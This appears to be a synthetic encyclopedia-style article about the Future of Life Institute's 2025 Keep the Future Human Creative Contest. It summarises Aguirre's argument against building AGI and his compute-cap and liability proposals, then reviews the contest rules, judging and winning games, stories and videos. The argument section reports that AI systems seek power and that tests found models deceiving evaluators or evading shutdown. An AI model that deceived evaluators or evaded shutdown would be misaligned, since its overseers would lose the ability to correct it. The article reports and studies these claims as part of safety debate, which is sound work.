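# The Keep the Future Human Creative Contest (Future of Life Institute, 2025)

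## The essay that entrants had to convey

In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the Keep the Future Human Creative Contest, a competition for digital works, from videos to games. FLI is a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies and was founded in 2014, according to FAD Magazine. On its *Creative Contest* page, FLI offered more than $100,000 in prizes for works that would bring the ideas of the essay "Keep the Future Human" to a wider public and move people to act on them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, FLI's co-founder and executive director, wrote the essay.

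The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human experts can, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at most cognitive tasks. Aguirre argues that nobody should build either for now, that governments should prevent it by law and treaty, and that the industry should make controllable AI tools instead. The full text takes two to three hours to read, according to its website, Keep The Future Human. That length partly explains why FLI wanted other people to retell it.

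Aguirre had been working on the argument since 2023. He published "Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future" in November of that year and a revision, Aguirre's *Close the Gates* (2024), the following September. In an earlier version, he had written that no AI could reliably carry out many steps of formal reasoning by itself. In 2024 he added a note that OpenAI's o1-preview now could. The draft was aimed at "superhuman general-purpose AI" and mainly proposed limiting computing power. In the final version, of March 2025, he defined AGI by three properties and based liability rules and risk tiers on that definition.

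### The argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarized the essay for Keep The Future Human as arguing that creating AGI is suicidal, that people are doing it to gain enormous benefits, and that they can get those benefits without AGI. Aguirre's own argument has more steps, some stronger than others.

Aguirre starts with the race to build AGI. OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were all founded with that goal, and the commercial incentive is obvious, since a company whose system can do any mental work could enter every industry. He expects dangerously powerful systems in years, not decades. He supports this partly with a table of abilities that AI still lacked in early 2025 and his guess at how each will reach human-expert level. For originality, he puts 50% on scaling up current techniques, 40% on combining them with other known ones and 10% on something new. For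 acting in the physical world, he puts 5%, 85% and 10% on the same three routes. Sentience is the outlier, at 85% for something new, but he doesn't think AGI requires it. These are one physicist's estimates, and they mainly show that he sees no obvious barrier to AGI.

The essay uses "full AGI" to mean a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can learn new ones, a bar that no single person meets. For legal purposes, Aguirre defines AGI instead as *autonomous general intelligence*, a system that is high in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. An appendix gives working definitions. Strong autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. Strong generality is a wide scope, including tasks nobody trained the system for. Strong intelligence is expert-level performance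 on the tasks the system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

Aguirre lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as strong in intelligence but not general, since it does one kind of job. In his view, only humans combined intelligence, generality and autonomy as of early 2025. The assistant that AI companies hope to sell would also combine all three. It would have a doctorate's worth of knowledge in twenty fields, and a user could hand it a thesis, a contract negotiation or an advertising campaign. It would act alone, move between unrelated jobs and do each at expert level.

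Systems in between are harder to classify. Aguirre lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as strong in intelligence, and it is at least as general as GPT-4, which he lists as strong in generality. The definition also counts a system as autonomous if people can *easily make* it perform many-step tasks unsupervised. People can do this with a language model by adding some software around it, so o3 could fall on either side of the line, depending on how much work a regulator regards as easy.

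Aguirre's argument depends most on the claim that nobody could keep AGI under control. Developers train an AI by rewarding its outputs, but they cannot tell what its goals are by examining the trained system. Feedback can teach a system what people approve of, but Aguirre knows of no method, even in theory, for making it care. He compares such a system to a psychopath who knows the rules and follows them when doing so is useful. Resources, influence and not being switched off help with almost any goal, so a capable agent has reason to seek them. He points to tests in which existing models deceived evaluators or evaded shutdown.

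Aguirre thinks that even if somebody solved the problem of making AGI obey, competition would still lead it to push people aside. A chief executive whose rivals let AGI make decisions at many times human speed would have to do the same or lose, until humans only click "yes, go ahead". The same pressure could lead to war between states. A country that sees a rival close to AGI expects to lose power whether or not the rival can control the system, so it has a motive to steal or destroy the system first. He expects a race that nobody stops to end either in catastrophic conflict or with the machines in charge.

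Aguirre gets from AGI to superintelligence by arguing that AGI would also be better than people at designing AI. He compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors, even if the bylaws told everyone to do what the fern wants. To support this formally, he cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics under which a controller needs roughly as many independent controls as the system has degrees of freedom. He concludes that uncontrollability "approaches a mathematical fact". That seems too strong. Ashby's law limits control over the outcomes a controller insists on, and someone who needs only a few things to hold, such as a working off-switch, can manage with far fewer controls. Aguirre allows for this in a note, where he hopes for systems with provable safety properties. The fern comparison is a good warning about present methods, but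 it doesn't prove that every possible method would fail.

His claims about speed have held up well. In March 2025 he described human-led AI research with AI assistance as active across the major labs, and autonomous self-improvement as not yet possible. In 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other labs' models included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI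 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but this assumes that the acceleration compounds, which is very uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has meanwhile slowed down alone, which Aguirre thought companies in the race could not do. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and calls this "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A race in which six weeks counts as a very substantial delay is close to the one Aguirre described. The two disagree about the remedy, however, as Amodei (2026) holds in *We Must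 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, while Aguirre wants them not to build AGI at all under present conditions.

Aguirre proposes building Tool AI, powerful systems that stay under human control because they lack the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A narrow system can be superhuman at its task without much computation; AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Developers can also join several limited components into a larger system whose workings people can follow. Where a tool does act by itself, Aguirre asks for a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

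Aguirre admits that holding off on AGI would delay cures for diseases, which he calls "a real cost". He answers that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, whereas a disaster would be permanent. Some people would die before those benefits arrived, so the argument works only if the danger is large. Readers who accept his claims about control will think it is. He concludes that companies under competitive pressure will not stop by themselves, so governments have to "close the gates" by deciding, through law and international agreement, not to build AGI or superintelligence.

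### The four measures

Compute oversight comes first, because the other rules depend on its numbers. "Compute" is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre wants developers to report the total for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4's training, or above a running speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The total includes data preparation and fine-tuning. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, the large model's training counts too, so developers can't use this method to stay under the threshold.

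Aguirre also proposes two compute caps, a total of 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running the model. The total cap was higher than any system that existed in March 2025 had reached. By his conversion, the speed cap is equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would reach the total cap in a little under four months at full speed. The worked example in the 2024 draft used lower caps of 10²⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Reasoning models probably explain the ten-thousandfold increase in the speed cap. Aguirre estimates that o3 needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to match human speed on a set of puzzles, the same figure as the final cap.

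An appendix outlines how the caps could be introduced. The US government would first ask companies to stop training runs above the cap. Within about a year, it would require registration of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chip makers would build in controls so that large clusters need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's agreed limits would have legal force in the member states.

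Enhanced liability is meant to work faster than regulation. Building or operating a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity and bring strict liability, which means the developer pays for harm without proof of fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could sue any of the companies involved and leave them to divide the damages among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and a judge could order dangerous work to stop. A developer would face only ordinary fault-based liability if it qualified for a "safe harbor" by showing that the system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed safe, or that it used no more than a tenth of the compute allowed under the caps.

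The tiered safety and security standards sort systems by the same three properties. In the table below, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Kind of system | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
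| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, with a non-removable kill switch |
| RT-4 | Any model above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The essay's slogan is stricter than its rules. The rules ban only the top tier outright, and only until an international agreement lifts the cap. A developer could legally build AGI below the caps by guaranteeing its safety, though Aguirre believes nobody can do that at present. He also concedes that a compute cap probably won't prevent AGI unless the cap is quite low. The caps are meant to stop superintelligence, while liability and licensing are meant to restrain AGI below them.

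### Two objections

Better algorithms let developers get the same ability out of less compute, so a fixed cap restricts ability less over time. Aguirre raises this problem himself, and his figures pose a difficulty for his proposal. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier AI improved at the same rate, then within five years a developer could match a 10²⁷ FLOP model with about 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which he proposes only registration. Hardware also gets about 30% cheaper each year on his figures, and together the two trends would cut the cost nearly 600-fold over those five years.

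He replies that the international agency could lower the cap to compensate, and that even a temporary cap buys time. He is right about the time, but lowering the cap is harder than it sounds because the agency would have to know how good the newest algorithms are, which companies keep secret. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so an inspector who only counted FLOP could have missed it. Aguirre's accounting rules also leave out trial models that researchers discard, so a company could search for better algorithms without using up its allowance. If the cap falls far enough, it starts to cover ordinary hardware, and supervising a handful of companies is no longer enough. The caps might work for a few years. After that, the proposal would have to rely on the liability rules and tiers, which depend on what a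 system can do and are much harder to verify.

The other objection is that rival states will not comply, and that if either the United States or China stops, the other will go ahead. Aguirre answers partly by pointing to the chip supply chain, in which one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced chips and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Chips can carry hardware that reports their location, limits which other chips they connect to, or disables them without a new licence. Members of the agreement would restrict exports to countries outside it, and the American pause could end if others refused to follow.

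This is a fairly convincing answer to cheating, at least while production stays so concentrated. It is less useful if a major power never signs. In that case Aguirre relies on self-interest. Once governments see that superintelligence would take power from whoever builds it, he argues, each has its own reason to abstain, much as fear of nuclear winter helped bring Washington and Moscow to arms control. He grants that the record of preventing great powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great". In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the United States could pause alone for only about that long before losing its lead. Aguirre's argument therefore works only if leaders in both countries already believe what the essay says about control, and in late 2026 even the head of a company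 that is slowing down accepts only part of it.

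## How the contest worked

FLI launched the contest on 3 September 2025 and took entries from 1 to 30 November. It planned to tell entrants their results in early December and announce the winners in mid-December. Registration carried no obligation, and in the rules on Keep The Future Human, FLI encouraged people who were unsure to sign up anyway so that they would get reminders. *A Song for a Better Future with AI* came from someone who signed up immediately with no idea what to make, then heard a singer on LinkedIn and decided to enter a song about Tool AI. The eight weeks before submissions opened gave undecided entrants time to find collaborators and read the essay.

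### What entrants had to send

Entrants submitted their work as a link to a website, a document or a cloud folder. They also filled in a form with a title, a short blurb, a featured image, information about the team and an explanation of how the work engaged with the essay's core ideas. FLI told them it would judge the whole package, including the title and thumbnail. This makes sense for work that has to attract viewers on YouTube or social media, where people decide whether to click before seeing any of it.

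On the form, FLI also asked entrants to rate their AI use from 0 ("not even spellcheck") to 10 (entirely AI-generated) and explain the rating in a sentence. Aguirre had already given his own essay a 3 in the acknowledgements of Keep The Future Human, for some editing and criticism by Claude and ChatGPT, joking that no such rating standard exists but one should. FLI allowed any amount of AI use and asked only that entrants be thoughtful about it. The judging criteria don't mention the rating, so reporting heavy AI use carried no stated penalty, though a judge who disliked AI-generated images could still mark them down as poor craft. The rules don't describe any way to check the ratings.

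The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accepted entries in any digital medium. Its twelve suggestions included a comic-book version of the essay, a tycoon game about how society handles superintelligence, a plank for a political party's platform, and the diagrams that the essay "should have had but didn't". In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, FLI said it was keeping the criteria broad to attract a wide range of work.

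Entries could take no more than 20 minutes to get through, or about 3,500 words for a written piece, which favoured works that a casual viewer would finish. The essay takes two to three hours to read, so entrants had to compress its argument heavily or choose a part of it. FLI thought the whole argument could be compressed, since it also suggested a 10-to-15-minute video covering all the main arguments.

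People of any age and from any country could enter, alone or in a team, as long as they supplied an English version of their work. Winners under 18 had to name a sponsor to receive the money for them, and teams decided how to split a prize. One person could submit several works but win with only one, which reduced the incentive to submit many.

Under the contest's strictest rule, FLI would disqualify any work that appeared online more than 48 hours before the results were announced. Winners had to be ready to publish within those 48 hours, while other entrants could publish at any time after learning they had not won. FLI presumably wanted the winning works to come out together, just before it directed people to them. Entrants could show drafts to friends, but they couldn't post a work online and use strangers' reactions to improve it. The judges also had no viewing figures, so they had to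 guess how far each entry would spread.

### Judging and prizes

Aguirre and colleagues at FLI judged the entries on three criteria, which the rules do not weight. For the first, an entry had to show that its maker understood the essay's key ideas, "explore or engage with them", and serve FLI's goals for the contest, which were to bring the ideas to more people, get others to think about them more deeply, start public discussion and motivate action. The second criterion was creative execution. The third, "accessibility and portability", was how easily a wide range of people could find and enjoy the work.

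The third criterion also covered the distribution plan, an entrant's written plan for getting the work to an audience. FLI called the plan optional, but because it counted in the judging, leaving it out was probably a mistake. FLI wanted to know who the audience was, which channel would carry the work and how people would hear about it. It warned that a broad audience is much harder to reach than a specific one. A special prize winner, cureadosities' *Popping the AI Barrier*, follows this advice closely. It is a series of Instagram posts with headings inspired by pop songs, made for young people, especially women, who learn more by scrolling than by reading. The last slide has questions for them about the essay.

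FLI advertised five grand prizes of $10,000, ten runner-up prizes of $5,000 and up to five special prizes of $2,500. The grand and runner-up prizes totaled $100,000. The special prizes, which were at the judges' discretion, could raise the total to $112,500, so the "+" in FLI's "$100,000+" depended on them. FLI suggested categories for the special prizes, such as the best explainer, the best positive vision of the future and the best entry by a team whose members were all under 21.

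Winners with particularly strong distribution plans could also get a grant of $500 or more to carry them out. Minimum grants to all twenty winners would have added $10,000. FLI also promised every winner a paperback of the essay and some merchandise, and everyone who registered a free merchandise item.

Splitting the money into up to twenty prizes was sensible. *Notes on how prizes may fail*, a post on designing such competitions, recommends offering many smaller prizes and warns that entrants can do good work but be judged in a way they didn't expect. FLI's long list of suggestions reduced that risk a little, but the judging criteria had no weights, so entrants couldn't tell whether a beautiful film with no distribution plan would beat a plain one with a good plan.

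To get more entries, FLI offered referrers a $30 Amazon voucher for each person they referred who completed a "sincere" submission, alone or in a team. The voucher didn't depend on the submission's quality. *Announcing a contest*, which launched a $100,000 contest for criticism of effective altruism in 2022, also asked for referrals, but said only that the organisers might reward the referrer if the work won. Rewarding referrals regardless of quality suited FLI's contest, which tried to draw in people who had never thought about AI, because nobody could know in advance which of them would make something good.

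### An example entry

Kayode Adekoya's *When the Machines Remembered Us* (2025) is an example of such a package. One of FLI's suggestions was a 3,000-word story about a person in 2050 who reflects on how humanity came to flourish, and Adekoya outlines one. Oluwatosin Olusegun, an economist and teacher in Lagos, records her last lecture of the semester. She remembers the 2020s as a time of deepfakes and governments racing for supremacy in AI. In the 2030s, countries sign agreements on AI ethics and schools start to teach "digital empathy". In 2040, an AI called Athena begins to reason about human ethics, and it recites an African lullaby to comfort a community grieving during a climate crisis. Later, 160 nations sign a charter that requires technology to serve human dignity, and every year citizens contribute stories and ethical comments that are used to retrain the AIs.

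Adekoya told the judges that the story turns the essay's abstract ideas into lived experience, and listed five themes that link the two, including human agency and "flourishing over domination". The story serves several of FLI's goals by offering a hopeful future, giving readers someone to care about, and setting the question in a country that people in Silicon Valley rarely mention when they argue about AI.

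The outline is much weaker as an account of Aguirre's argument. Aguirre holds that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, yet Athena seems to do so after training on moral dialogues. Nobody in the outline blocks AGI development, caps computing power or makes developers liable for harm. Olusegun even concludes that "safety is not in walls or code", whereas Aguirre's plan relies on legal limits and on controls built into chips. The rules allowed judges to treat these differences as a misunderstanding of the essay or, more generously, as a way of exploring it.

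The craft is hard to judge from an outline. The lullaby is a good, concrete scene, but most of the policies around it are vague. The economist's name also changes to Amara in the epilogue.

Adekoya's distribution plan was aimed at young professionals, researchers, students and policymakers across Africa and the wider Global South, plus people already involved in effective altruism and AI safety. This is a broader audience than FLI advised. Adekoya planned to publish the story on a Substack newsletter and a Facebook page, both called The AI Guardian, with groups such as Effective Altruism Nigeria helping to share it, and to run a two-week social media campaign and an online discussion. Of the $500 grant, $150 would go on paid promotion, $100 on visuals, $100 on an audio version, $75 on the discussion and $75 on outreach through partner groups. The budget is workable, but the plan doesn't include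 follower numbers for either channel, so a judge would have had little basis for estimating its reach. Adekoya's post doesn't include the entry's result.

### Should Aguirre have been a judge?

Aguirre judged works about his own essay, and because he runs FLI, the colleagues who judged with him worked for him. An entrant who wanted $10,000 had a reason to agree with the essay, or at least to keep any doubts out of the work.

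The rules didn't exclude critical entries. A critic can understand the essay and engage with it, and a good rebuttal might have started more public discussion than another summary. But FLI hoped to motivate action "to further the ideas", and a work that told people to go ahead and build AGI would have done the opposite. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, a review of the 2022 contest for criticism, advises readers of that contest's announcement to ask what the organisers seem likely to reward and what they don't want. By that test, FLI wanted supporters, since none of its twelve suggestions is a rebuttal and none of its sample categories for special prizes is for criticism. Someone who shared Aguirre's fears but doubted that compute caps would work might still have had a chance, but it's hard to imagine a prize for someone who thought the fears were baseless.

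In FLI's defence, it said openly what it was paying for. The contest page opens with the aim of spreading the essay's ideas, so the contest was clearly not presented as a neutral inquiry into whether Aguirre is right. Other groups have run similar contests. The *AI Safety Arguments Competition* offered $20,000 in total for short, effective arguments that AI safety is important, for use with policymakers, technology managers and researchers. An organisation that commissions outreach can choose its message, and an essay's author is well placed to notice when a retelling gets it wrong.

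Funders who want to test their own views design their prizes differently. In 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%. It offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved this estimate down to 10% or up to 45%, so entrants could win by arguing in either direction. An outside company also chose a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, and the fund offered further prizes for work the panel found informative. Nick Beckstead wrote after leaving the fund that FTX's bankruptcy made it very unlikely that anyone would be paid.

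In-house judging was therefore defensible for a contest about outreach, as long as nobody takes the prizes as evidence that the essay is correct. It was a bigger problem for the outreach itself, because the works had to persuade strangers, and Aguirre and his staff knew the argument too well to stand in for them. Many entrants were probably poor stand-ins too. *A Song for a Better Future with AI* came from a writer who had argued in 2023, before reading Aguirre's essay, that people don't need AGI for an amazing future. Because entrants couldn't publish their works early, a work could go from a maker who agreed with the essay to judges who agreed with it without any outsider seeing it. A few judges from the audiences that entrants hoped to reach, such as students in Lagos or teenagers on Instagram, could have told FLI which works held their attention.

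## The winning works

The contest drew more than 300 entries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), the newsletter announcing the winners. A year earlier, FLI's *Superintelligence Imagined* contest (2024) had drawn more than 180. The judges awarded five grand prizes, ten runner-up prizes and nine special prizes, although the rules had promised at most five special prizes. No more than 8% of entries won a prize. FLI says only that the prizes totaled over $100,000. At the advertised rates, the 24 prizes would have cost $122,500.

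The newsletter describes the five grand prize works and links to a separate list of the other winners, without naming the runners-up or the special prize categories. Some makers have reported their own results. The Instagram series by cureadosities won a special prize, and the song *A Song for a Better Future with AI* received an honorable mention, a level that appears in neither the rules nor the newsletter. Another song, *PaperClip Apocalypse*, received a $500 marketing grant from the contest, according to its Manifund page, where its makers are raising money for a music video and a short documentary. Under the rules, only prize-winning works could get such a grant, so either the song also won a prize that its makers don't mention, or FLI made an exception.

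*A Song for a Better Future with AI* is meant to add feeling to explanations of AI safety, which are usually dry, and to express optimism about Tool AI better than a forum post could, though its writer admits that a song may not be ideal for explaining the subject. "PaperClip Apocalypse" is meant to draw attention to AGI as "We Are the World" drew attention to famine in Africa, preferably with help from celebrities. Songs like these might get someone to look up the essay, but they have little room for its argument compared with the five works that won grand prizes.

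| Work | Makers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI After Tomorrow" | Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi | Cooperative board game |
| "The Alignment Game: Can You Keep the Future Human?" | Radina Kraeva | Interactive policy simulation |
| "Will AI Destroy Humanity?" | Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder | 3D animated explainer |
| "The Choice Before Us" | Nick Shapiro | Browser game about an AI company |
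| "The Button" | Vaibhav Jain | Short story |

### The explainer and the story

"Will AI Destroy Humanity?" covers the most of the essay. It explains the race to AGI, the four measures Aguirre proposes and what viewers can do themselves. One of the contest's goals was to motivate action, but this is the only grand prize work whose newsletter description mentions anything the audience can do.

The measures are the hardest part to fit into 20 minutes, because they depend on one another. It is easy to say in a short video that Aguirre wants a limit on computing power, but much harder to explain why he also wants liability rules and licensing. The title suits YouTube, but it calls for a prediction, while Aguirre mostly writes about a decision people still have to make.

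The narrator of "The Button" is an alignment researcher, someone who tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. She works at a fictional leading AI lab and is terrified that it will win the race to AGI. The essay presents the race in terms of incentives, so a reader can still picture the people involved as greedy or foolish. That is harder when the narrator is frightened but keeps going to work.

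FLI calls the viewpoint of people inside the companies the most overlooked in the conversation about AI safety. That is doubtful, since the same newsletter promotes a podcast interview with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, about how the race undermines safety. Fiction can still offer something an interview with a former employee can't, a narrator who doesn't yet know how things will turn out. The story seems to include much less of the essay's remedy. FLI mentions no law or treaty in its description, and a reader could reasonably conclude that researchers like her should just resign. Aguirre expects the pressure on companies to be too strong for resignations to be enough.

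### The board game and the policy game

"The AI After Tomorrow" is a print-at-home board game in which two players work together to find four Solutions that will contain an AGI before six Consequences occur. The essay also has four measures, though FLI doesn't say whether the Solutions are the same ones. Control seems more achievable in the game than in Aguirre's view, since players can contain an AGI that is already on the rise, which he thinks would fail.

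The bigger change is that the players are on the same side. Nobody plays a company that wants to be first or a government that distrusts the other government. Getting such rivals to cooperate is the hardest political problem in Aguirre's plan, but the rules assume cooperation from the start. *Race to AGI* (Abecassis, 2024) takes the opposite approach in a board game made during a course on AI governance. Its players are American AI labs that compete for prestige and income while trying not to be beaten by foreign adversaries, lose control of a rogue AI, or lose control to the US government. Aguirre would consider that last outcome closer to a solution than a danger.

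A semi-cooperative game would fit the essay better than either. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, which discusses a game for about 50 people, considers a rule under which everyone else loses if the AI reaches its goal. The human players have a reason to work together to restrain the AI, but they can still sabotage one another. Aguirre similarly describes the United States and China as rivals who would both lose to a superintelligence.

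"The Alignment Game" casts the player as an "AI Policy Czar" who makes seven decisions in 2025 and 2026 about compute limits, AI autonomy, liability and global collaboration. Each decision changes public trust, international cooperation and the risk from AGI, and together the decisions lead to one of six endings. Of the three winning games, this one is closest to the essay's politics, because it has a government make the decisions. Because the game tracks risk, trust and cooperation separately, a choice can improve one and worsen another, which is easy to forget when reading a list of recommendations.

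Even with only two options for each of its seven decisions, the simulation would have 128 paths, so each ending has to cover many different sets of policies. The czar is also more powerful than any real official, who would need a legislature to change liability law and other governments to agree to an international limit on compute. Aguirre's plan needs both changes, and a player who gets a good ending in seven decisions may underestimate how long they would take.

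### "The Choice Before Us"

Shapiro's game resembles the tycoon game that FLI suggested, except that the player runs a company instead of a society. Shapiro, who sometimes makes games professionally, explained it on the forum LessWrong in *A browser game about AI safety*. The game is intended for friends and relatives who have heard of AI alignment but don't see why it matters.

It is an incremental game, in which a player slowly earns a resource, spends it on upgrades that earn it faster, and repeats. A well-known example is Universal Paperclips, where the player makes ever more paperclips. Its designer, Frank Lantz, says in Most Agreeable Pastime's *Universal Paperclips is the best browser game since Cookie Clicker* (2017) that he likes the genre because people don't intuitively understand exponential growth, but a good clicker game lets them feel it. The genre suits an argument about AI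 that helps to build better AI, where slow early progress is a poor guide to what comes later.

In "The Choice Before Us", the player starts with a small AI lab. As the lab grows, a rival appears and a race begins. The rival steals the lab's resources if the player builds too slowly, and everyone loses if the player builds too fast and neglects alignment. Late in the game, the player's actions can support or oppose an AI safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and have to shut down. By then the world has started to depend on the player's lab for advances in medicine, materials and climate technology, so there is still pressure to continue. The player wins by building Tool AI that is limited in scope and helps people without replacing them.

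The game's upgrades illustrate the essay's definition of AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. One LessWrong reader enjoyed realizing that the game had been offering the three separately, each as a way to level up. Each upgrade is useful on its own, so a player can assemble the dangerous combination without ever deciding to build AGI. Judging by the descriptions of the five works, this is probably the best teaching in any of them.

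Shapiro also made the interface misbehave as the player's AI grows more powerful, so that misalignment would feel real and a little unsettling. The post warns readers that this is intentional, presumably because some might mistake it for a bug. The effect is clever, but it makes misalignment easier to notice than Aguirre expects it to be. An AI like the psychopath in his comparison would keep the interface working perfectly until it no longer needed the player's trust. A more faithful version might show no signs of misalignment, but it would be a worse game because players would lose without knowing why.

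Another LessWrong reader had hoped for a more realistic Universal Paperclips, but after playing for about a minute expected to be somewhat confused at first. Universal Paperclips was confusing too, the reader wrote, but players at least knew they were supposed to make paperclips. The reader was also annoyed that the text appears slowly, one letter at a time, which holds up fast readers. Neither reader was part of the game's intended audience. LessWrong readers usually know what AGI is, so they are likely to recognize the three upgrades, while a relative who has never heard the term might not.

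### A game that a company wins

The player of Shapiro's game wins by running a company well, so someone who finishes it could easily conclude that the world needs the right people in charge of the leading lab. Some AI companies make roughly this case for themselves. Aguirre argues against it in his essay and leaves the decision about AGI to governments.

The safety framework reduces the conflict by ending the race with the rival, which otherwise continues however well the player behaves. Choosing whether to support the framework is also a realistic part of running an AI company. The Keep The Future Human contest page accuses the big technology companies of lobbying aggressively against regulation while admitting the risks. A player who opposes the framework to stay ahead will understand why a company might do this.

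But the framework comes late, and in Shapiro's account it mainly affects the rival. Once the rival is gone, the outcome again depends on the player's judgement, whereas Aguirre's rules would also bind the player's own lab, whatever its intentions. The game also presents an optimistic picture of enforcement. A rival that cheats will probably be caught, and Shapiro doesn't describe the rival as being in another country, beyond a regulator's reach.

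There are good reasons for this design. A game about an ordinary citizen who writes to a legislator and waits would be accurate but very dull. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* says that a game without victory conditions would be more scientific, but includes a way to win because players would otherwise be dissatisfied. Shapiro says that "The Choice Before Us" is not a simulation and that some of its trade-offs are there for fun. Shapiro's game fits the essay well in showing why a company finds it hard to stop, but Kraeva's game better shows who should stop the company.

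### What the rules assume

Viewers of an explainer may agree that competition makes careful people cut corners and still believe that they would do better themselves. A game lets them try, and a player who has just skipped safety work because a rival was close has learned something about the race that is hard to get from a video. *AI Lab* is a browser game about training models before the money runs out. Its maker built it because a game can make people feel the incentive to cut corners, whereas most explanations of alignment are abstract. The forum post *AI safety the hypothetical video game* proposes a similar game in the hope that players will come to empathize with people who want to speed AI up, and be frightened by where that leads.

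A weakness of the games is that their designers chose the incentives. In "The Choice Before Us", a slow lab loses resources because Shapiro wrote a rule that lets its rival take them. If the rival were slower, careful players would win comfortably and might come away reassured about the real race. In "The Alignment Game", Kraeva likewise decided how much a compute limit reduces the risk from AGI. Someone who makes an explainer has to support such claims with reasons that viewers can dispute, whereas players see only the result and may think they discovered it themselves.

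Games between people are somewhat better evidence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that academics have been refining since 2019. According to the article, six years of play validate the fear that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe AI. "Validates" is too strong, because academics also wrote this game's rules. Still, the players choose whether to race, even if the rules encourage it. None of the three winning games can show whether people would race each other, because two have a single player and the third has two players who are allies.

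### Audiences

FLI's newsletter goes to more than 70,000 subscribers, but neither it nor Shapiro's post gives viewing or play counts for the winning works. The nearest figures are for Project Basilisk, another incremental game about an AI lab, which was not a contest entry. *Making and Meeting Moloch*, by the game's designer, reports that nearly two-thirds of the people who started the first version left in under five minutes, and that less than 1% had finished it after a day. The game was meant to take about 80 minutes, and that version was only half complete, so a contest entry of 20 minutes or less should do better.

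Nearly half of the people who gave up on Project Basilisk had clicked around without understanding what to do. The designer added a tutorial, and players who completed it finished the game four times as often as those who didn't, although patient players were probably more likely to do the tutorial. The LessWrong reader's confusion in the first minute of "The Choice Before Us" matters because early confusion can make players quit, and the safety framework and the misbehaving interface come later. Someone who leaves after five minutes has run a growing AI company but seen almost none of Aguirre's argument. An explainer also loses viewers early, but its makers can put the main claim at the start.

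The contest was meant to reach people who have never thought about AI, and Shapiro's willingness to trade realism for fun may help with that. It suits that goal better than the priorities of Project Basilisk's designer, who ranked meaning first and fun last and refused to simplify the hard choices to keep more players. Ratings for that game split between people who hated it and people who loved it.

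These games may also date quickly. In the discussion under *AI safety the hypothetical video game*, a commenter who had come across "The Choice Before Us" doubted that anyone could make such a game polished enough to go viral before changes in AI made it obsolete. That seems too pessimistic about Shapiro's game, which depends on a race between two labs and very little on what any particular model can do. LessWrong readers were still comparing new games to Universal Paperclips eight years after it came out. Kraeva's "The Alignment Game" is more likely to date, because players decide policy for 2025 and 2026, and those years are almost over.

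## The contest's part in FLI's public campaigning

FLI had run two creative contests about AI before this one, and all three had different tasks. In 2022, entrants had to imagine a good future with AGI. For this contest, in 2025, FLI paid people to explain why nobody should build AGI for now.

### From hopeful worlds to a policy argument

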